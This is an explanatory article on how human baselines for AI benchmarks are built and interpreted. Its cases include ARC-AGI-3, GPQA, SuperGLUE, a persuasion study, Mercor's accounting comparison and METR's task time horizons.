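# Human baselines in AI capability evaluations: how they are built and what they show

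## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is a measure of how well people do on a set of tasks. Researchers use it to interpret an AI system's result on the same tasks. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with a rule for marking the answers. The people whose performance is measured are called baseliners.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 under the test's standard setup (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation makes and runs, is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of moves the model made with the number people made, rather than giving the share of games it won, so readers can't interpret it without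 knowing who those people were.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize paid each of them about $130 plus $5 for every game they finished, allowed one attempt per game, and never mentioned AI. Individual people did much worse than the foundation's headline that humans can solve 100% of the games. The counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

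OpenAI estimated from the same gameplay logs, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a motive to find a low human figure because its models were doing badly at the time, but ARC Prize's own counts also suggest a low figure. Alberto, however, wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a piece for the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that humans "reliably score >90%". A reader who believes Alberto will see 70% as a failure, although it is above the average tester's score by OpenAI's estimate. The hidden games used for the official scores are also harder than the public ones.

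### The parts of a baseline

A baseline has five parts, and the claim that "AI matches people" changes its meaning when any of them changes.

| Part | What it settles | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What people and models attempt | Games that at least two people had solved in full |
| Reference population | The group of people the baseline represents | Members of the public with no special training |
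| Working conditions | Time, tools, pay, information, number of attempts | One attempt, in person, no scratch pad or code |
| Scoring rule | How an attempt becomes a number | Human moves divided by the model's moves, squared |
| Summary figure | How many people's results become one number | The median among people who finished the level |

The choice of tasks can determine the human result in advance. According to the test's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about ten people tried each candidate game, and any game that fewer than two of them solved went back to its designer. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" therefore follows from how the games were selected, and it would be true whether two people in ten solved each game or all ten did.

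GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, shows more clearly how the reference population affects a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with more than half an hour of web access per question on average. A model that scored 50% would be well above the baseline set by people from other fields, but below the one set by specialists.

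A model's score also depends on the conditions it works under. ARC Prize tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The second setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize argues for the first because it gives every company's model the same interface, but it now reports both scores.

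A score of 70% is easy to misread because models with very different abilities can earn it. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap so that one unusually short solution cannot dominate the total. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. A model could therefore reach 70% by finishing every level with about 20% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on seven games in ten and finishing no levels in the rest.

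ARC Prize has already changed the summary figure once. At launch in March 2026, the reference player was the second-best of ten, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize later switched to the median, because a single lucky run could set the standard for a level. That raised scores by only half a point. The decision to exclude people who failed a level from its baseline matters more. In the public game that two of fourteen people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical person who succeeded, which is harder than matching the typical person who tried.

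### Who does the work, and what gets compared

Four working arrangements recur in this field, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them:

- a person alone, like the ARC-AGI-3 testers
- a person with ordinary tools, like the GPQA non-experts with their web access
- a person with AI
- AI alone, with nobody steering it

An unaided baseline comes from people working without AI help, whether or not they have ordinary tools. An AI-assisted baseline comes from people who were allowed to use a specified AI system. Uplift is the difference that AI help makes to what a person achieves.

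Comparing AI alone with unaided people is relevant to whether a model could replace a person in a job. It doesn't show whether the model would outperform the same people using AI, as many of them now do at work. "AI alone" also needs to be defined, because the model may have tools that the people lack. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize warns that the result reflects the model and its tools together.

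Comparisons also differ in whether they measure score, time or cost, and a model can beat people on one measure but not another. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games scored 99.9% and cost about $18,800, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Even if people finish only two in five attempts, as they did on the public games, each solved game costs about $35. On these figures, the model scored far higher than people but cost about ten times as much.

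ARC Prize also gives a much lower human cost, under a tenth of a cent per game, by counting only what the brain's energy would cost as electricity. This seems a strange comparison, because the model's cost is a market price that has to cover more than electricity, and nobody can hire a person for the cost of their brain's energy.

Evaluations also differ in how they treat time. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not thinking time, so a model can deliberate for any length of time before each move, while the human testers got through about nine games in 90 minutes. Other evaluations measure a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes people.

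### Validity, reliability and the ceiling effect

Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a measurement. Early ARC-AGI-3 scores were accurate, but they gave weak support to the conclusion people drew from them, that models could not work out unfamiliar rules. At least part of the gap between people and models seems to have come from perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by rewriting five of the public games as short strings of text, which removed most of the need to see shapes on a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and the human advantage in number of moves did not reappear. This evidence is limited because the rewritten games were only approximate copies and the public originals were easier than the official set.

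Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement would give the same answer. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, researchers showed 25 participants two phrases, one about a phone line being dead and one reading "a dedicated line", and asked whether "line" had the same meaning in both. Eleven said yes and fourteen said no. The item came from a published benchmark whose official answer was yes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) reports similar splits on most of the six items the researchers tried. A human score based on a few such judgements depends heavily on which people were asked.

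A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that differences in ability are no longer visible. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A difference of a point or two in that range could be noise.

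### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the "superhuman" models

All of these problems appeared in the first well-known case of language models overtaking a human baseline. GLUE was a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance by hiring crowdworkers, giving them 20 practice examples per task, and taking the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. The majority answers scored 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model at the time.

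Nangia and Bowman had good reasons to call their figure conservative. On the items where all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7, while the model BERT gained much less. Linguistics PhD students had earlier scored about five points higher than the crowdworkers on the grammar task. Models outscored the crowdworkers at spotting duplicate questions after training on 364,000 examples, but BERT scored below them when Nangia and Bowman cut its training to 1,000 examples.

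By early July 2019, less than two months later, a model on the leaderboard had reached 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) had meanwhile introduced a harder successor, with an estimated human score of 89.8, nearly 20 points above the paper's best system. Models closed that gap in under two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, but added that a model with a higher average score than humans does not necessarily beat them on every task. People still went on to describe models' language understanding as "superhuman".

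Tedeschi and colleagues examined how the human scores were produced. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that the models answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they answered 100 out of 3,245. Sampling makes the human score less precise, though it does not in itself favour the models. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, and the top models led by less than four. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Some human scores came from majority votes and others from averages of individuals.

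The answer keys also contained mistakes. In one reading exercise, "Mass of the object" counted as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful person loses marks on an item like that, while a model trained on thousands of similar items can learn the key's quirks. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability, and that the data could not show people to be better either.

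GLUE and SuperGLUE no longer distinguish between leading models, and developers now test them on long professional and scientific tasks.

### What baselines are for, and what errors cost

The oldest use of a human baseline is to track AI progress. If the baseline is too low, a test looks solved too early, as happened with GLUE, and researchers have to build a new one. Errors in how the model is tested can be just as misleading. When OpenAI changed two memory settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The first score therefore largely reflected the software configuration rather than the distance between AI and people.

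Forecasts about work also use human baselines. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 benchmark, which draws on real projects in consulting, finance and design. Other forecasts extrapolate the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Lee reports that this length doubles every six or seven months. If the people timed took twice as long as practised staff would, every date in such a forecast would be about half a year too early. Lee worries more about validity, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas much real work depends on other people and on shifting goals. Mistaken forecasts harm firms that stop hiring too soon, and workers and governments who prepare for the wrong change or prepare too late.

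Human baselines matter most when a developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger protections. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tightened its safeguards accordingly. When a threshold refers to human performance, which not all do, a baseline that overstates what people can do can cause the developer to miss a dangerous model, while one that understates it can lead to needless restrictions and delays for a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is usually worse, so a safety tester may reasonably prefer a baseline that errs on the low side. That baseline would be a poor choice for tracking progress, because models would appear to match people before they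 did.

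## Choosing the people and the working conditions

The choice of people can affect a comparison as much as the choice of model. On GPQA, specialists scored nearly twice as high as skilled people from other fields. Pay, practice, time and tools also affect the result, and testers usually have to decide all of them before seeing any data.

### The reference population

The right reference population depends on the claim. A claim about general abilities, such as working out the rules of a new game, requires a baseline from ordinary members of the public. A claim about a job requires one from people who do that job, and a claim that a model exceeds the best people requires one from top performers.

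The specialists' score on GPQA shows the level that trained people reach, and the outsiders' score shows whether a clever person could find the answers by searching. The outsiders mostly couldn't, scoring 34% with half an hour of searching per question, only nine points above the 25% that *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives for random guessing. These scores also help testers check their recruitment, because a new group of supposed specialists that scores near 34% probably comes from the wrong field.

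A PhD in biology covers only part of the field, so each expert who takes the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, gets only questions that match their own specialism. A companion test on human pathogens does the same. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the testing of a language model called Beam, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio puts the median expert on the companion test below 31%. A model that scores 31% therefore beats the typical specialist on questions in the specialist's own field, even though the score looks low.

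Letting each expert answer only the questions they know best sets a demanding standard, because the model has to answer all of them. That suits a safety test, where the worry is that a model could replace specialist advice. But the experts answer different questions, and some subsets may be easier than others. A tester can reduce this problem by scoring the model on each expert's subset and counting how many experts it beats.

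*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of persuasion, makes the most thorough comparison of reference populations. It compares AI models with five groups of people. In three of its four experiments, a persuader chatted by text with a stranger about a British policy issue, and the stranger rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The table shows the shift in opinion compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

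| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Laypeople picked by tournament | 87 | £24 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
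| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 to 14 points, nearly three times as much as random laypeople but only about 1.4 times as much as the coached debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. A comparison with random laypeople alone would have shown an AI advantage of 8.2 points, but not whether skilled people could match the models.

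Professional experience does not guarantee a stronger human baseline. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, yet they did no better than laypeople selected through an online tournament. Canvassers presumably do most of their persuading in person, and usually to raise money, so typing arguments about policy may have used little of their skill. Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this explanation in their fourth experiment by asking canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children to raise money for the same charity. The people they spoke to could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The conversations were still in text, so the result is little evidence of how well canvassers raise money in person.

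Students are easier to recruit than professionals, but they can make a weak standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares eight language models with 42 students on essays from the Thai bar exam. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the students 12.04, both below the conventional pass mark of 15. It would be accurate to report that the models did better than the average student, but readers could wrongly conclude that the models are good enough to practise law.

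Testers also need to keep records of who took part. ReliabilityBench, a set of questions on topics such as arithmetic and geography, has answers from 189 residents of the US and UK aged 19 to 78. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the data contain no information about individual participants. As a result, nobody can work out how graduates or older participants did.

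### Recruitment and screening

Anyone who comes top of a test has probably had some luck, so the scores used to select people tend to overstate their ability. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to take part in the main study. To avoid this bias, they then measured the selected people again in new conversations, and the 7.2 points in the table comes from that second measurement.

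A proper human baseline for GPQA Diamond, the version of GPQA that developers most often report, requires a second measurement with specialists who had no part in choosing the questions. Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Because of this selection, the original experts would score 100% on it. The specialists' published score of 65% isn't a baseline for Diamond either, because it describes the full set of 448 questions.

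Testers also exclude some people after testing, usually for lack of effort. ARC Prize discarded sessions in which people raced through the games with little engagement, and it counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 moves. The first rule seems fair, but the second is harder to defend, since a person who gives up after 20 moves has failed too. Both rules tend to raise the human success rate, so testers should set them in advance and publish the result with and without the exclusions.

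The *ARC-AGI-3* baseline screens people further by counting only those who finished a level. *ARC-AGI-3* also gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the last level carries a third of the marks. People reach that level only by completing the earlier ones, so its baseline usually comes from the smallest and most able group.

This affects how to read the scores from late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard setup in November, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models. At 100%, the model is far better than a typical tester and may also be much better than the people who succeeded. ARC Prize found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The scoring rule caps the credit for efficiency, so two models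 could both score 100% even if one needed far fewer moves than the other.

### Pay and incentives

Pay has to make effort worthwhile without rewarding the wrong behaviour. When ARC Prize offered testers a $5 bonus per game, some abandoned hard games to look for easy ones. ARC Prize said they had misunderstood the incentive, but their response was fairly reasonable, because a tester who is stuck can earn another $5 sooner by moving on.

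The timings suggest that milder versions of this behaviour were common. Staff asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30, but the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for a successful one, so most people who failed gave up long before the limit. Some were surely stuck for good, but others might have succeeded with a stronger reason to continue. The human success rate therefore measures persistence as well as ability, whereas a model that runs until it wins or uses up its moves cannot quit early.

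Hackenburg and colleagues tied pay more closely to performance. Debaters could earn up to about £15 per conversation if they matched the AI's persuasiveness, and they averaged about £8.50. The four best persuaders in the group also won prizes of between £250 and £1,000. The canvassers competed for the same prizes and earned a much higher hourly wage, but had no bonus for each conversation. Because the human groups differed in incentives as well as skill, their ranking is somewhat uncertain. The difference in incentives is unlikely to explain the AI's lead, which held against every group.

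### Practice and instructions

People work more slowly and score lower when they have never used the test's interface. Whether to train them first depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize gave no training because it wants to measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, and the first level of each game serves as a tutorial. For most professional tasks, unfamiliar software only adds noise. Testers can check for this by seeing whether a person's scores rise from the first task to the last, and if they are still rising at the end, the baseline is too low.

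Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters about five practice conversations each, then tested whether more preparation would help. In two four-hour sessions, 43 returning debaters used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that a lack of practice was not holding the debaters back much. The researchers also checked for fatigue and found no decline over a persuader's run of conversations.

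Models can benefit from preparation too. Researchers at Duke University built supporting software around a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, but not software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. That seems about right for a comparison with ordinary people, who have a lifetime of general experience but have never seen the games.

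The instructions given to people and models need the same care. ARC Prize tells models in its standard prompt that they are playing a game and should try to win, which is roughly what the human testers knew. The instructions differed more in the persuasion study. The researchers prompted the AI to rely on information, the strategy that earlier work had found most effective, while people mostly used their own judgement. In 71% of human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. The AI's lead over people in those conversations was 6.0 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that its lead did not depend on which strategy people reported.

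### Time and tools

A time limit that is too short turns a test of ability into a test of speed. The usual sign is that many attempts are still unfinished at the cut-off. ARC-AGI-3 passes this check because the median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

Speed can explain an AI's advantage over people. In the persuasion study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the length of theirs. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

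Which comparison is better depends on the question. A campaign that uses a chatbot has no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted result is the better guide to what AI could do to public opinion. The restricted result is better evidence about whether AI argues more skilfully word for word, and it appears that AI does not. Readers who see only the headline will probably assume that the AI won on skill.

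Tools raise a similar conflict between realism and control. GPQA let outsiders search the web to show that searching would not be enough. A tester who allows web searches today also has to deal with AI-written answers in search engines. Hackenburg and colleagues kept AI text out by disabling copy and paste, and they stopped persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. These rules protected the unaided baseline but prevented persuaders from pasting in prepared arguments, as a real campaigner might. The researchers acknowledge that the restrictions may have slowed people down, which matters because speed turned out to be decisive in the study.

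### Giving people and models the same items

In the cleanest design, people and models do identical tasks, and the markers don't know which answers came from models. The Thai bar-exam study did this by mixing the eight models' essays with those of the 42 students.

Shared questions also let researchers compare more than averages. The models' mean was about a point higher than the students', but five of the eight models scored at or below the median student, and the best student scored 21, higher than any model. On one question about business partnerships, three models scored zero or one. They did better on questions that required more mechanical use of legal rules. If the students and models had answered different questions, researchers could not have told whether such a pattern came from the law or from the choice of questions.

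A test can be unfair even when humans and models get identical items, because the way the items were created can favour one side. This is the main problem with a prominent study of accountants.

### The Mercor accounting study

In October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, published a comparison between accountants and language models. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor recruited 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. Each worked without AI help through four month-end closes, the routine in which an accountant settles a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

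The accountants averaged about 37%. Scores on individual tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI help improved accountants' work, but the model's perfect scores without an accountant left no room for improvement.

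It is unclear whether 37% is a fair measure of what accountants can do. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. Barton calls the participants junior, and by that standard they did slightly better than expected. But with five and a half years of experience and a professional licence, they could also be considered mid-level, in which case they scored about 18 points below expectations. With only 12 participants, sampling error makes the result more uncertain.

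The expectations were low because of how the tasks had developed. Mercor adapted them from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark of 100 longer tasks on which the best model scores 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The task writers originally wanted tasks that AI models would fail. As models improved, they added realistic but easily missed details that built on one another. For example, an accountant who overlooks a late bill that belongs in the previous month gets that month's expenses wrong, and therefore also the profit and everything calculated from it. A single oversight can lose the accountant most of the marks, even if the rest of the work is sound.

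Making these tasks harder for models probably ended up favouring models over people. The added traps test whether someone can keep track of every detail in a large set of files, and newer models have become extremely good at that, while people have not improved. Mercor simplified the tasks for the study, but the traps remained.

The working conditions lowered the human score further. An accountant who closes a company's books every month knows which supplier bills late and which colleague to ask about an odd entry. The participants had never seen these companies and had nobody to ask. One of the people who wrote the tasks told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". The wide spread in scores fits that explanation but could also reflect differences in skill.

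A follow-up could separate these causes fairly easily. Markers could give credit for later steps that were correct given an earlier mistake, which would show how much of the 63% shortfall came from errors carrying forward. Mercor could also let half the accountants ask questions of someone who knows the company. If either change raised the average substantially, the original figure would reflect the test's design more than the accountants' ability.

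Some of the findings would hold even with a higher human baseline. Claude Opus 5 beat even the best accountant in the study, and earlier models had already passed the accountants' average of 37%. GPT-4o scored close to zero, but OpenAI's o3 passed that average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. If the average had been 55%, as the authors expected of mid-level staff, models would still have passed it by GPT-5 at the latest. The cost comparison is also fairly robust. Barton puts the cost of each marking criterion met at $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants. Doubling the human score would halve the accountants' figure and still leave them about 25 times as expensive.

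A model's working conditions also affect its score. Mercor (2026) capped what each model could spend per task on the full benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored about 13% with a $1 limit and 56% with a $50 limit. A spending cap limits a model much as a deadline limits a person, so a comparison should state both.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells expert-made data and evaluation work. Fortune (2026) reported that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. Barton argues that the most useful benchmarks will increasingly contain work that no single person could do, some of it requiring many experts and tens of hours to build. This argument may be correct, but Mercor would gain business if customers accepted it. Barton is open about the study's weaknesses, including that it left out client communication and other large parts of the job. The study is strong evidence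 that AI now beats accountants working alone on unfamiliar, detail-heavy files, but much weaker evidence about accountants in their own offices.

### Tests without a measured human figure

Some of the best-known benchmarks have names that suggest a comparison with people but don't make one. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained for experts to review. The contributors of the best questions received prizes from a $500,000 fund.

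The results table lists eight models and no people. Phan and colleagues nevertheless describe a large gap between the models and the "expert human frontier", and they argue that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance. It is unclear which expert they mean. The person who wrote the question about the hummingbird's tendons knows the answer, but another ornithologist may not, and no single person could do well across all the subjects. The expert reviewers judged whether questions were good, which is different from sitting the exam.

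Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) nevertheless puts human experts at about 90% in their own fields, next to a score of 48.4% for a Google model. It names no study behind the 90%. The number may be a sensible guess, but readers will take the difference of more than 40 points for a measurement. Models' early scores were also low partly because Phan and colleagues had removed the questions that models could answer, as they acknowledge. Researchers could get a real baseline by giving specialists questions in their own field that other people had written, as the Virology Capabilities Test does.

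Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that people should find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers judged that people could solve it easily, without special knowledge. They therefore built the benchmark on the assumption that people would succeed. They set out to compare the models' errors with how hard people find the questions, but their headline results include no human score.

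For a single attempt at an easy question, the assumption is probably close to the truth. It is less safe for the stricter measure that the benchmark emphasises, which requires a model to be right every time across repeated runs and similar questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. People also make mistakes, especially on fiddly tasks like naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Someone who is right 98% of the time and slips at random would get four in a row right 92% of the time. Unless researchers test people in the same way, they can't tell how much of the models' 14-point shortfall from a perfect score is due to the models being less reliable than people.

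## Measuring how long tasks take people

A human baseline can record how long people take instead of how well they score. The best-known such baseline comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks and used the times to place models on a scale of minutes and hours.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model's own working time is usually shorter. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

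Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, so the same scale can cover GPT-2, which had a horizon of seconds in 2019, and models from 2026 with horizons of many hours. But the scale keeps working only if evaluators can find longer tasks and determine how long they take people.

### From people's times to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take people a few seconds each, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from about a minute to about 30 hours. The easiest of these involve looking up a fact on Wikipedia. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only a few examples of the conversion. The remaining seven are research problems from a set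 called RE-Bench, and METR assigned each a length of eight hours.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience in the relevant field. They worked in the same computing environment as the models and could not use AI. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other participants. METR's own staff did the very short tasks, with a timer that stopped as soon as they chose an answer.

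METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For three successful attempts, that means multiplying the times together and taking the cube root. A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does, which suits data with a few very long times. In the original study, 21 HCAST tasks had no usable successful attempt, so METR's researchers estimated their length from similar tasks and from trial runs that people had done to check that the tasks worked.

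Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits this curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is the time a human takes to complete it. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, and β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. Because the logarithms are to base 2, the expression inside the inner brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the model's horizon. When *t* equals *h*, that number is zero and *p* is one half.

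Suppose a model has *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6. An eight-hour task is one doubling beyond its 50% horizon, so its predicted success rate on that task is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.8. At that length, β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) = 1.39, so the task is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which makes it about 48 minutes long. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the same ratio that Kwa and colleagues typically found.

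A model with an even chance of success at a given task length can still do much better on some tasks of that length than on others. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of a little over two hours. According to METR's page, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, the points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a margin of error of about 19%.

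### What to do with failed attempts

People failed many of the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or in about 460 attempts if only HCAST is included. The failed attempts, between 38% and 49% of the total, did not affect the measured times.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth stops at 8 hours without a solution. The geometric mean of the successes is 4 hours and their arithmetic mean is 4.7. Both means exclude the fourth person, who would apparently have needed more than 8 hours.

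Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include the fourth person's attempt as "more than 8 hours". The simplest version, an exponential model, assumes that the chance of someone still working finishing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long they have already spent. The estimated mean is then the total time everyone worked divided by the number of successes, (2 + 4 + 8 + 8)/3, or 7.3 hours.

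METR's 4 hours should be compared with 4.7 hours, not 7.3, because 7.3 is an arithmetic mean and METR's figure is a geometric mean. A log-normal model, which assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, suits METR's data better and also produces a geometric mean. For these four people, it gives about 5.3 hours, a third more than METR's method.

The effect on METR's actual data seems to be about as large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, included the failed human attempts and found that models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A four-hour horizon would become 5.1 to 5.9 hours. METR's treatment of failures therefore makes models look less capable.

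METR left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length, as one of the paper's main authors at METR explained in a note about the method's limitations. Someone who misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after an hour hasn't shown that the task takes more than an hour. Counting that attempt as unfinished work would make the task look too long. But discarding every failure makes tasks look too short, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that METR acknowledges this bias. The best figure is probably between the two estimates. METR could narrow the range by using its screen recordings to separate people who ran out of time from people who made an unrelated mistake.

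### Long tasks that nobody timed

The newest models succeed at most short tasks, so their time horizons depend heavily on the long ones. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 have estimated lengths.

The data are better for the suite as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates and that a task typically had about four human attempts. But *Efficiency vs Capability* found no measured length above 18.5 hours among the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that people had completed.

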